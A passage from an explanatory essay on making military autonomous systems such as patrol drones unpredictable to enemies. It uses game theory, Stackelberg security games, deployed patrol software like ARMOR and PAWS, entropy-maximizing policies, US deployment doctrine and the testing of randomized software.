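Making designs different enough is hard, however. The vision transformer used a different type of network from KataGo's but shared its weakness to rings. Keeping old versions in service is not a good substitute, because the attackers in the nine-round experiment generally beat earlier versions of their victim as well as the version they had trained against.

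Secrecy is most useful when it denies the enemy a working copy. Without one, the enemy has to rely on contact with the real system, which is slow and visible, or on a similar system that may have different flaws. But a patrol drone has to fly where people can see it, and some drones will crash where the enemy can recover them. A single captured copy may undo years of secrecy. Hiding a simple rule also doesn't help much if the enemy can discover it in ten trials.

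Secrecy also keeps friendly researchers from finding flaws. KataGo's developers could start training it on ring positions because outsiders had been free to attack the program and publish what they found. The owner of a secret system must pay its own testers to look for such flaws, or it may first learn of them from an enemy.

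## How does deliberate randomization prevent exploitation?

Secrecy protects a defender only until the enemy learns the system's policy. Randomization can still protect the defender after that, because an enemy who knows every probability in the policy doesn't know which action the system will take next. But the probabilities have to suit the targets, and a defender who chooses them carelessly can end up worse off than one with a fixed plan.

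### Finding the right mix

A player using a *mixed strategy* picks an action at random, with probabilities the player has chosen. Suppose the depot has an ammunition store worth 3 to the intruder and a fuel store worth 1, and the drone can guard only one of them each night. The intruder gains nothing at a guarded store, and the army loses whatever the intruder gains. The intruder has watched long enough to know how often the drone guards each store, but must choose a target without knowing which one the drone is guarding that night.

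If the drone always guards the ammunition, the intruder takes the fuel and the army loses 1. Flipping a coin each night is worse, because the intruder goes for the ammunition and finds it unguarded half the time, so the army loses 1.5 on average.

To find the best mix, let p be the probability that the drone guards the ammunition. An intruder who goes for the ammunition gains 3(1 − p) on average, and one who goes for the fuel gains p. The intruder will choose whichever is larger, so the army does best when the two are equal:

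3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4

The army then loses 0.75 on average, whichever store the intruder chooses.

| Drone's plan | Intruder's best target | Army's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the fuel | Ammunition | 3 |
| Flip a coin | Ammunition | 1.5 |
| Always guard the ammunition | Fuel | 1 |
| Guard the ammunition three quarters of the time | Either | 0.75 |

Any p between 2/3 and 1 beats the best fixed plan, and any p below 2/3 does worse. An army that is unsure of the exact figures should therefore guard the ammunition too often rather than too rarely.

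These figures are averages. Under the best mix, an intruder who always goes for the ammunition will get it one night in four, whereas the army never loses it under the fixed plan. If losing the ammunition would be a disaster, the army should give it a higher value in the calculation, which moves p closer to 1.

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the best mix has a matching guarantee on the other side. An intruder who goes for the ammunition a quarter of the time and the fuel three quarters of the time gains 0.75 on average wherever the drone is. The army can thus keep its average loss down to 0.75, and the intruder can keep it from falling any lower. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* establishes that the two guarantees meet in every game with two players, a finite number of actions and directly opposed interests. If L(p, q) is the defender's average loss when the defender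 uses mix p and the attacker uses mix q, then:

min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q)

On the left, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities before choosing, and on the right, the defender knows the attacker's. The two sides are equal, so a defender using the best mix loses nothing by revealing the probabilities. The best mix has an exploitability of 0, compared with 0.25 for always guarding the ammunition and 0.75 for the coin flip.

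*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes macaques that played against computers using the best mix of moves for their game. The macaques came to choose the same hand more than 90 percent of the time. This did not hurt their results, because no other choice would have done better on average.

### Stackelberg security games

Attackers and defenders don't always have directly opposed interests. For example, a terrorist may gain publicity even from a failed attack. Security planners therefore often use a *Stackelberg security game*, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker observes its probabilities before choosing a target.

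Each target t has four payoffs. Let D_g(t) and D_u(t) be the defender's payoffs from an attack on t when it is guarded and unguarded, and let A_g(t) and A_u(t) be the attacker's. If a guard covers the target with probability c_t, the average payoffs from an attack there are:

D(t) = c_t · D_g(t) + (1 − c_t) · D_u(t)

A(t) = c_t · A_g(t) + (1 − c_t) · A_u(t)

The defender wants the coverage probabilities that give the best result once the attacker has picked the target with the highest A(t). This is awkward to calculate directly because the attacker's choice changes with the probabilities. The usual solution is to assume the attacker's choice and check each possibility in turn:

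1. Pick a target t and assume that the attacker will choose it.
2. Find the coverage probabilities that maximize D(t), subject to A(t) being at least as high as the attacker's payoff at every other target, and to the number of guards available.
3. Repeat this for every target and keep the best result.

Step 2 is a *linear program*, which means maximizing a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software can solve linear programs quickly. The depot example has two, and both give p = 3/4.

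Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards:

| Target | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 |

With this coverage, the attacker's average payoff is 0 at every target. By convention, an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender would prefer. Here that is target 1, and the defender loses 0.5. The defender can get almost the same result without relying on the convention by guarding target 1 slightly less, so that the attacker prefers it. Under the best fixed plan, which guards targets 3 and 4, the defender loses 2 when the attacker goes to target 2. If the guards instead cover every target half the time, the attacker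 goes to target 4 and the defender loses 6.

Letting the attacker see the probabilities can even help the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a small game in which a player gets a payoff of 1 if both sides move at the same time, but 2.5 if that player visibly commits to a coin flip between two actions. The commitment gives the opponent a reason to choose a reply that is better for the player who made it.

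#### Large schedules

The number of possible schedules grows very fast with the number of guards and targets. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets, and a straightforward calculation would need a probability for each. Sinha and colleagues mention a passenger-screening problem in which the defender has more than 10³³ options.

The computation is harder when there are several types of attacker. If four types can each choose among eight airport terminals, the straightforward method needs a linear program for each combination of choices, 8⁴ = 4,096 in all. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, found that this method could handle only two types within a 20-minute limit. Their own method, which considers each type separately instead of listing the combinations, handled four within 80 seconds.

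Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain that the payoffs depend only on whether a guard covers the target under attack, not on where the other guards are. The calculation for 100 targets therefore needs only 100 coverage probabilities instead of 17 trillion schedule probabilities.

The planner must then turn those probabilities into schedules that people can follow, which isn't always possible. Suppose an air marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. No mix of these two schedules covers flights 1 and 3 half the time each while leaving flight 2 uncovered. Planners can add such restrictions to the calculation, or start with a few workable schedules and keep adding others that improve the result.

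### Randomized patrols in use

Airports, ports and wildlife parks have used security games to plan patrols since 2007. These systems assign people rather than weapons, but their defenders, like the depot drone, have too much to guard and an opponent who may be watching.

#### Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, airport police in Los Angeles began using software called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to place checkpoints on roads into the airport. In November they began using it to assign dog patrols to the eight terminals. The software calculates a probability for each possible assignment, then randomly draws a schedule that officers can override.

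Pita and colleagues used their own model to compare ARMOR's weighted probabilities with equal ones. For one Friday, three dog teams using weighted probabilities gave the police an average payoff of 1.37, while six teams using equal probabilities gave them −1.47. These results depend on the model's payoffs being right and on attackers responding as predicted.

The evidence from the airport itself is informal. Pita and colleagues report praise from the police and several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who helped build these systems, also reports that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly and that police kept using ARMOR for ten years. More smuggling or better searches could also have raised seizures, and neither account compares the airport with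 one that didn't use ARMOR.

#### Air marshals and ports

The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted IRIS, or Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling, in 2009. The service had only thousands of marshals to protect tens of thousands of commercial flights a day. Ordóñez and colleagues report that entering four payoffs for each flight in a test week would have required 10,284 numbers. The designers instead asked for 114 values describing flight features and calculated the payoffs from those. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration independently evaluated IRIS and found it useful, but they give no figures for its effect on security.

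The Coast Guard tried PROTECT, which plans boat patrols, in Boston before extending it to other ports. The Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) described testing in New York and a task spanning 361 ports. Boston's patrol records show that boats went out much less on one day of the week than on others before PROTECT was introduced, but not afterward. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists also judged the patrols a better deterrent than before.

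Perrault and colleagues note that crews reported more illegal activity in the port without any extra boats. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the increase can't be attributed to randomization alone. The records are good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but weaker evidence that the port became safer.

#### Fare evasion in Los Angeles

The best field test targeted fare evaders on trains, who are far more common than terrorists. The first random schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then built a version that could give officers a new plan from wherever an interruption had left them. They compared it with the existing patrol planning method over 21 days in 2013, and Perrault and colleagues report that officers using the new version caught significantly more evaders.

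*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls this trial the largest field evaluation of security games up to then, by duration and number of officers. The trial compared whole planning systems, so the improvement may have come partly from sending officers to better places or from coping with interruptions. Most fare evaders also don't study patrols for weeks beforehand.

#### Wildlife patrols

Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda once had only 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometers. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where poachers will set snares and then plans patrols. In a first test in Queen Elizabeth, another Ugandan park, rangers searched two rarely patrolled areas and found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 percent of past months. In an eight-month test of 27 areas, they found ten times as many snares per kilometer in areas PAWS rated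 high-risk as in those it rated low-risk.

These results strongly support the predictions but provide little evidence about the value of randomization. A park could use the same predictions to plan a fixed patrol, which might work well until the poachers noticed it.

Perrault and colleagues also describe drones that look for poachers with heat-sensitive cameras and can flash a light to warn them off. These drones resemble the depot drone more closely than the other systems do. In simulations, the best plan was to flash whenever a ranger was nearby and, with a certain probability, when no ranger was.

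Suppose a ranger is nearby 20 percent of the time, and a poacher gains 1 by carrying on undisturbed but loses 2 if caught. The poacher should leave if the chance that a ranger is nearby is at least one in three. If the drone always flashes when a ranger is nearby, it can also flash up to half the time when none is, because a flash then still means a one-in-three chance of a ranger (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). At that rate, poachers would leave 60 percent of the time, although rangers are nearby only 20 percent of the time. If the drone flashed any more often, poachers would do better to ignore the light.

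#### Why the evidence on attacks is weak

Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that a patrol system works. If an airport would normally suffer one attack every 20 years, it would have a 61 percent chance of going ten years without one even if its patrol system had no effect. *Security Applications* (2009) acknowledges that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once a system is in use, and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) warns that computer scientists' usual evidence, such as proofs that a schedule is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether such a system works.

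The case for randomization therefore rests mostly on the mathematics, along with direct evidence that the patrols became less regular. This shows that an enemy can no longer rely on a fixed timetable, but not how many attacks the change prevented.

### Why people randomize badly

People are poor at producing random sequences, so a commander who varies a patrol without software may leave patterns in it. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* notes that people tend to avoid repeating a number immediately and often reuse particular pairs. They also misjudge randomness. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation* describes experiments in which people considered sequences of coin tosses more random when they switched between heads and tails 60 to 70 percent of the time than when they switched half the time.

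The Los Angeles police told Pita and colleagues that before ARMOR they had alternated their checkpoints. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on one road would know to expect the next one elsewhere, though the alternation may have felt unpredictable. Similarly, if a guard at the depot changes direction on 65 percent of laps, an intruder who always predicts a change will be right 65 percent of the time.

Trying to outwit an opponent can make a person easier to predict. In *The Paradox of Unpredictability*, a 2025 study, one group of participants produced sequences and another tried to predict them. Those who tried to be random alternated too much, as people usually do, while those who tried to be unpredictable repeated themselves too much. New participants then tried to predict sequences generated to match each group's habits, and they found the repetitive ones easier. The paper's proposed explanation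 is that a successful guess strengthens people's belief in repetition but not in alternation.

The predictors in that experiment were people, who seem to notice repetition more easily than alternation. A computer that counts both could exploit either habit. People can also be slow to find a pattern. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites an experiment in which people playing against computers with regular habits typically gained an advantage only after tens of rounds.

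Still, people can be somewhat unpredictable. *On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker and a defender each have 10 points and invest some of them in a fight. If the attacker invests more than the defender, the attacker takes whatever the defender held back. Otherwise, each side keeps what it did not invest. In an experiment with 200 people, players who varied their investments more were harder to predict, especially when they occasionally invested an extreme amount.

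But extreme investments are usually a poor choice in this game. An attacker who invests all 10 points can win at most 10, the same amount they would keep by not attacking. An attacker using the best mix never invests more than six. De Dreu and colleagues found that unpredictable play left both sides poorer, and they attribute it to attackers' desire to win at any cost. An army that adds bad tactics for variety has the same problem as the army that flips a coin to guard its ammunition.

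Software can follow the right probabilities, whereas people may get bored or feel that a store is "due" for a visit. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's errors come from a general way of sampling possibilities, in which each idea tends to lead to a nearby one. A random number generator doesn't have this tendency, but an enemy who recovers its seed may be able to reproduce every draw.

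People can also make a randomized schedule predictable again by overriding it. ARMOR lets officers require or forbid a checkpoint, for example when they have intelligence about a particular road. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent changes can completely alter the probabilities, so the software alerts officers when they force an unlikely schedule or forbid a likely one. A commander can avoid some of these overrides by setting limits in advance on what the system can randomly select.

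### When the assumptions fail

The best mix depends on the values the defender assigns to the targets. Suppose the ammunition is really worth 4, not 3, but the drone still guards it three quarters of the time. The army then loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average, the same as if the drone had always guarded the ammunition. At a true value of 5, the average loss is 1.25, so always guarding it would be better.

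An error can do even more damage when the attacker and the defender value targets differently. In the example from Sinha and colleagues, suppose an unguarded target 4 is worth 11 to the attacker instead of 10. The attacker will then prefer it to target 1, and the defender's average loss rises from 0.5 to about 4.7. The defender can reduce this risk by planning for a range of possible payoffs and choosing the schedule with the best worst case, but that schedule will perform somewhat worse if the original estimate was right.

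Defenders can also learn what an attacker values by trying different schedules and seeing how the attacker responds. This suits wildlife parks, where poaching is frequent enough to provide data. Rangers at Murchison Falls, for example, remove more than a thousand snares a year. The method doesn't suit airports, which can't wait for enough attacks to learn from.

The calculation also assumes that a guarded store is safe. If the intruder can still lure the drone away with a goat, the true average loss will be higher than 0.75.

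#### An attacker who cannot observe

Some attackers strike without studying the patrols, perhaps because watching is dangerous or the guards are undercover. If the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the defender's best mix of patrols is the same whether or not the attacker watches. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of other security games, the mix that is best against an attacker who watches is still a sound choice against one who doesn't. The main condition is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. A dog team that can visit only one terminal meets this condition, but an air marshal usually doesn't, because a marshal who covers an outbound flight usually has to cover a return flight too.

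The result is less reliable if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as in a coordinated drone attack on several depots. In simulated games with multi-target attacks, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best schedule against an attacker who could observe it was often not a sound choice against one who couldn't.

#### An attacker who makes mistakes

Early systems assumed that attackers would always find their best target. Later ones often use a *quantal response* model, in which better targets are more likely choices but not certain ones:

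q_t = e^(λA(t)) / Σ_s e^(λA(s))

Here q_t is the probability that the attacker chooses target t, A(t) is the attacker's average payoff there, and λ measures how carefully the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the target with the highest average payoff. PROTECT's designers chose λ = 1.5 after Coast Guard experts ruled out both extremes.

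At the depot, an intruder with λ = 1.5 will sometimes go for the worse target. The army can exploit this by guarding the ammunition about 84 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, which cuts its average loss from 0.75 to about 0.71. But an intruder who chooses perfectly will then always go for the fuel, which is unguarded about 84 percent of the time, and the average loss will rise to 0.84. The army therefore risks an extra loss of 0.09 to save about 0.04.

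*Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that models of imperfect attackers improved defenders' results in experiments. Such models seem a good choice against poachers, whose past behavior rangers can study. They are riskier against an enemy who has trained an adversarial policy, since that enemy may make few of the mistakes the models predict. The minimax mixed strategy gives up the extra gain but limits the loss against either opponent.

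#### An attacker who sees the draw

A mixed strategy works only if the attacker cannot learn the result of the draw in time to use it. If the drone hovers visibly over the ammunition store, the intruder can take the fuel that night, whatever probabilities the army used. The army could delay the draw, hide the drone, or have it move between the stores at random during the night.

One guard's position can also reveal another's. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender with three targets covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half. Targets 1 and 3 each have a 50 percent chance of protection, but an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that target 3 is open. Drones that start from the same random seed have a similar problem, since an enemy who watches one may learn what the others will do.

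Predictability is harder to avoid with moving patrols, because a drone can't jump from one side of the depot to the other. Researchers study this problem as a *patrolling game*, in which a guard moves along a network of paths. According to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), such games assume that the intruder already knows everything about the patrol. The guard often chooses its next move with probabilities that depend only on its current location, although the best policy may require remembering the whole route.

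Suppose the depot's fence has four corners, three minutes' flight apart, and the drone turns back at each corner with probability 0.3. An intruder at the north corner needs seven minutes to get in and out. If the drone flew a fixed loop, it would be away for twelve minutes, and the intruder would always succeed. With random turns, the drone has a 30 percent chance of turning back at the next corner and returning after six minutes.

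But if the intruder has a friend with a radio at that next corner, the intruder can wait to hear that the drone has carried on. The drone then cannot be back at the north corner for another nine minutes, whichever way it turns later, which is more time than the intruder needs. To prevent this, the drone would have to be able to turn back anywhere along the fence, and do so often enough that a report from one corner would be little help in predicting its return.

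## Can a system be predictable to its commander but not to its enemy?

A drone that can turn back anywhere along the fence is hard for an intruder to time, but its commander can no longer tell where it is from the time alone. The main proposal for keeping it predictable only to its commander is to fix the outcomes while letting the drone vary its moves. The army sets limits that the drone may not leave, called an operating envelope, and the drone chooses at random within them. The commander knows the limits and the probabilities, but each choice stays secret until the drone acts on it.

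At the depot, the envelope might keep the drone within 50 meters of the fence, forbid it to cross the road to the village, and require it to pass every corner at least once every 20 minutes. Within those limits, the drone could vary its speed, direction and turning points. The commander would still know that the drone would stay out of the village, and that more than 20 minutes without a pass at any corner meant a fault. An intruder who had read the same rules would not know exactly when the drone would return.

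Crews of American warships already set limits in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors prepares "packages" of automated behavior for the Aegis combat system before each deployment. The captain can then activate them as needed. The paper describes only the fixed limits, not random choices within them.

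Cryptographers similarly distinguish a cipher's method from its key. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its method, provided the key stays secret. The drone's limits and probabilities are like the method, and each draw is like a key. The army could therefore show the method to its lawyers, its testers and perhaps its allies without revealing tonight's patrol.

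But a drone gets much less protection from this than a cipher does. A modern cipher may have 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so guessing the right one is hopeless, whereas an enemy who has to guess among three routes can be right at least a third of the time. The drone also reveals each random draw by flying the route, so it needs a new draw for every flight. The army can let the commander know the draws in advance by sharing the random seed, but then it has to guard the seed.

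### Entropy above a performance floor

Random choices usually cost something, because the system sometimes takes an option that is worse than the best one. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, worked out how random a policy can be without losing too much performance. They measure randomness by *entropy*. If a system takes action i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is:

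H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A system that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among three actions has 1.58 bits. An enemy who knows the probabilities and can ask yes-or-no questions about the next action will need at least H questions on average to identify it. For a policy π that covers many situations, Paruchuri and colleagues add up the entropy in each situation, weighted by how often the system gets into it. They then solve this problem:

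maximize H(π), subject to R(π) ≥ R_min

Here R(π) is the policy's expected performance and R_min is the lowest acceptable level. In ten simulated drone patrols, the policy was deterministic if the owner accepted no loss of performance, and could be as random as possible if the owner accepted about half of the best expected performance. The performance figures came from a random number generator, so they don't indicate how much performance a real patrol would have to give up.

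Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the enemy knows the policy and can tell what situation the drone is in, while the drone's owner knows nothing about the enemy's aims. Their method is therefore useful when nobody can assign the target values that a security game requires. Its weakness is that it treats every kind of surprise as equally useful. Choosing between the depot's ammunition and fuel stores by coin flip gives the highest possible entropy, but the army loses twice as much as it would with the best mix. An army that knows roughly what the enemy wants should use that knowledge instead of maximizing entropy.

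### A floor for the average or for every trip?

Suppose the army uses a drone to carry supplies from the depot to an outpost. It can fly by three routes, which succeed 95, 93 and 80 percent of the time, and the army has set a floor of 92 percent. An even mix of all three succeeds (95 + 93 + 80) / 3 ≈ 89 percent of the time, which is too low. If the drone takes the third route with probability q and splits the rest evenly between the other two, it meets the floor when:

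94(1 − q) + 80q ≥ 92, which gives q ≤ 1/7, or about 14 percent

| Mix of routes | Average success | Entropy (bits) | Enemy's best chance of guessing the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route only | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| First two evenly | 94% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 43%, 43% and 14% | 92% | 1.45 | 43% |
| All three evenly | 89% | 1.58 | 33% |

The mix with the highest entropy above the floor is about 46, 39 and 15 percent. Its entropy is less than 0.01 bits higher than that of the 43-43-14 mix, but an enemy who guesses the most likely route will be right slightly more often. If the enemy has only enough soldiers to ambush one route, the 43-43-14 mix is better.

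If every trip must meet the floor, the drone cannot use the third route. Its best option is then an even mix of the first two, which raises the enemy's best chance of guessing the route from 43 to 50 percent. That increase is modest, but a higher floor could make it much larger. If every trip must meet a floor of 94 percent, the drone can use only the first route and is completely predictable, whereas the same floor on the average would still allow an even mix of the first two.

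The choice between these limits matters most when the drone is armed, because the law applies to each attack separately. Suppose the three figures are instead the chances that an attack from each direction will harm no civilians. Under the 43-43-14 mix, about one attack in seven comes from a direction with a 20 percent chance of civilian harm, and the lower risk of the other attacks can't be used to justify it.

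An army might answer that before the draw, every attack has a 92 percent chance of harming no one, so every attack meets the floor. The arithmetic is correct, but the defense is weak under Article 57, because the army could have reduced the danger by removing the third direction from the draw. Even drawing between the 95 and 93 percent directions may need a military reason, such as avoiding an ambush. The law also sets no fixed percentage, so the limit would have to depend on the target and the circumstances. For example, an attack from the third direction might be lawful if no other direction is open and the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

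Designers can also write strict limits into the calculation. In *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Chen, Li and Yin (2022) require a system to complete its task with probability 1, and then make its behavior as unpredictable as possible over the long run. Users write the task in a formal language that can express rules such as "never enter the village" and "keep returning to every corner". Chen and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best policy efficiently. Their guarantee holds for a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, so someone still has to show that the real drone stays within its limits.

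### The American military's attempt

The US Department of Defense adopted a similar idea for its forces as a whole in its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), which told them to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable". Allies and enemies were to have no doubt about America's commitment to deterring aggression, but enemies were not to know where its forces would appear next. CNAS's *How the United States Can Get More Strategic Bang* (2018) criticized the military's tendency to repeat the same deployments and exercises in the same places every year. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Dynamic Force Employment*, Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that a schedule showing where each aircraft carrier would be in three years "telegraphs American punches".

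The Navy tried the idea almost immediately. In July 2018, the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts came home after three months at sea instead of the typical seven, and an admiral suggested that they might leave again at any time. Meyerle and MacSleyne (2021), in *What to Expect When You Don't Want Your Adversaries to Know*, report that the homecoming had no band and no balloons. They credit the new approach with making the force more flexible and better able to work with allies. But sailors' families had to live with possible sudden deployments, and complex maintenance schedules could be changed only to a limited extent. Some European allies complained that surprise operations in the far north sent mixed messages about the American presence. Russian or Chinese forces might also mistake an unexpected deployment for preparation to attack.

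The plan also depended on having ships to spare. Confrontation with Iran in 2019 and 2020 brought back long deployments to the Middle East. The carrier Nimitz spent a record ten months at sea, much of it in and around the Persian Gulf. Meyerle and MacSleyne recommend keeping the idea but leaving the vast majority of deployments steady and predictable.

RAND's *Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?*, a 2021 brief based on work for the Army, is more skeptical about irregular deployments. It rates them as unlikely to improve deterrence of Russia or China, since both could probably predict large movements of American forces. It finds more promise in openly demonstrating that the United States has several ways to fight, which would force an enemy to prepare for all of them. As with a cipher, the enemy may know all the options as long as it can't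 tell which one will be used. RAND had only limited public information about Russian and Chinese intelligence. It was also judging whether unpredictability would prevent a war, so an irregular schedule might still make a carrier harder to ambush once a war had started.

The main text of the Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) drops both the slogan and "dynamic force employment", the 2018 name for the flexible deployments. It emphasizes "campaigning", a planned sequence of military activities toward set goals, though it still treats the ability to deploy forces "at the time and place of our choosing" as valuable.

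The department released its next strategy without warning on a Friday evening in January 2026, and Breaking Defense's headline, *A national defense strategy that could leave adversaries and allies guessing* (2026), suggested that allies would face uncertainty too. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticized the strategy for relying on allies to defend themselves while keeping an American ability to "launch decisive operations against targets anywhere", which it argued made the allies' share of the work look optional. If allies can't tell what the United States will leave to them, they no longer have the predictability promised in the 2018 slogan.

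### When moves change outcomes

Random choice inside an envelope is safe only if every choice leads to an acceptable outcome, and designers may not know in advance which ones do. If the depot drone flies clockwise at dusk, for example, the low sun may dazzle its camera along one side of the fence and make it mistake the goatherd for an intruder. The designers can add a rule against flying clockwise at dusk, but each such rule leaves the drone with fewer choices.

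Several systems can also cause harm together even when each stays within its limits. Paruchuri and colleagues describe two drones that protect food convoys from a landmine, which may lie on the left or the right of the route. The drones can't communicate, and they destroy the mine only if both shoot at the correct side at the same moment. If one shoots left and the other right, they leave the mine in place and damage the route. Both shots are permitted, so setting limits for each drone separately doesn't prevent the mistake.

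Paruchuri and colleagues' method for teams randomizes one drone's policy at a time, accounting for what the other may do. In three-step simulations, the pair reached an entropy of 3.62 when they had to keep at least half of their best performance, but only 1.06 when they had to keep at least 90 percent. Lowering the penalty for a mismatch allowed more randomness. The drones could also match their random choices by sharing a secret seed, though watching one would then help an enemy predict the other.

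### Soldiers and civilians nearby

People near an autonomous system often need to anticipate its moves as well as its results. An autonomous supply truck that braked at random would endanger the drivers behind it, even if it never left its route or broke the speed limit.

Robotics researchers call behavior *legible* when it helps an observer work out what a robot is trying to do. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) contrasts this with obfuscation, in which the robot chooses actions consistent with several goals. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati tried to achieve both at once.

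In their example, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and a truck will deliver two of the four. There are six possible pairs. A friend with access to a barcode database can tell which factory each package came from, but an enemy can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages they are, while the enemy still has all six pairs to consider.

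This approach works only because the friend has information that the enemy lacks. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that if both observers see the same things, the robot cannot be clear to one and unclear to the other. The robot must also know what each of them can see. Even then, it may have to be less clear to its friend to confuse its enemy. On a scale where 1 means that the friend knows the goal and the enemy has ruled out no possible goals, the researchers' faster method averaged between 0.24 and 0.36 on three of the more complex planning problems.

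An army can give its own soldiers the extra information. The mortar crew at the depot could carry an encrypted receiver that shows the drone's next few turns, although the army would have to guard the receiver as carefully as the seed. Civilians are a much harder problem because the goatherd sees the same drone as the intruder, who may be standing in the same field, and any warning to the whole village will probably reach the enemy too.

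The army can't make the drone's moves predictable to the goatherd without making them predictable to the intruder. It can tell both of them some of the drone's limits, such as that it never flies low outside the fence and never follows anyone across the road. Civilians' safety therefore has to depend on these limits alone, and they must be simple enough to learn and remember. Where people have to react to individual moves, as drivers do on a public road, the army should probably make the truck drive predictably and accept the risk of an ambush.

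### When the enemy uses the limits

An enemy who knows the limits can plan around them. A drone that never goes more than 50 meters from the fence can't chase an observer who stays 60 meters from it. If the drone must also pass each corner at least once every 20 minutes, a gunner who hasn't seen it at the north corner for 15 minutes knows that it will arrive within the next five.

Randomization may also help little when narrow limits leave few choices, like the ban on flights over Bosnia that restricted the F-117s' routes in 1999. If a drone has only two permitted routes, the enemy can put a gun on each. Feldman and colleagues warn that enemies will also try to exploit the requirement that weapons comply with international law. If a system is not allowed to fire near a school, an enemy may put a rocket launcher beside one, even though using civilians as a shield is illegal.

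Wider limits would give the enemy less to exploit, but would also allow more unwanted outcomes. Another remedy is to publish an outer limit and keep a tighter one secret. The army could tell the villagers that the drone never goes more than 50 meters from the fence, then set a new secret limit between 20 and 50 meters each night. An intruder who found one night's limit by tethering goats would have to start again the next night.

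That remedy doesn't work for every limit. If the drone must land whenever it loses radio contact, an enemy with a jammer can ground it every night. If the army made the landing random, the drone would sometimes keep flying when nobody could stop it.

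## How can a system that acts at random be tested and certified?

A depot drone on a fixed loop is easy to test. The tester runs it in a simulator, saves the path, and runs it again with the same inputs after every software change. If the new path differs from the saved one, the change affected the drone's behavior. If the drone draws its turns at random, two runs with identical inputs will usually differ even when nothing is wrong, so the tester has no single expected path to compare with. A bad turn seen in one run may also not reappear in the next. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which applies lessons from aviation certification to AI, concludes that repeating a test cannot verify a system whose output is random by design.

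The tester can still check rules that every run must obey, such as never crossing the road to the village, and can also check how often the system makes each choice. If the drone should turn back at 30 percent of corners, then 10,000 simulated corners should produce between 2,910 and 3,090 turns about 95 percent of the time. A count of 3,300 after an update would be good evidence that the update had changed the probabilities. But a correct version will also fall outside the range about one time in twenty, so the tester has to repeat a failed check before concluding that the software is faulty.

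### What a fixed seed restores

Most software makes its random choices with a generator that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of draws. The same seed always produces the same draws. To reproduce a drone's bad turn from an earlier flight, a tester needs the seed, the recorded sensor data and the same software version, since the seed determines only the draws.

Fixed seeds also let engineers compare a system's behavior before and after an update, but a new random choice can disrupt the comparison. Suppose an update adds a random choice of speed at takeoff. This choice uses the first draw in the sequence, so each turn now uses the draw that previously went to the next turn, and all the paths change even though the turning rule is the same. Engineers can prevent this by giving speed and direction separate random number generators.

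A drone that passes with 1,000 seeds may still fail with another of the about 4.3 billion values a 32-bit seed can take. Developers who always test with the same seeds may also end up adjusting the software to suit those seeds, so some tests need new ones. Before the drone enters service, the army has to disable the function that lets testers set the seed, because an enemy who gets into the software could use it to choose the drone's patrol that night.

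### How many clean trials are enough?

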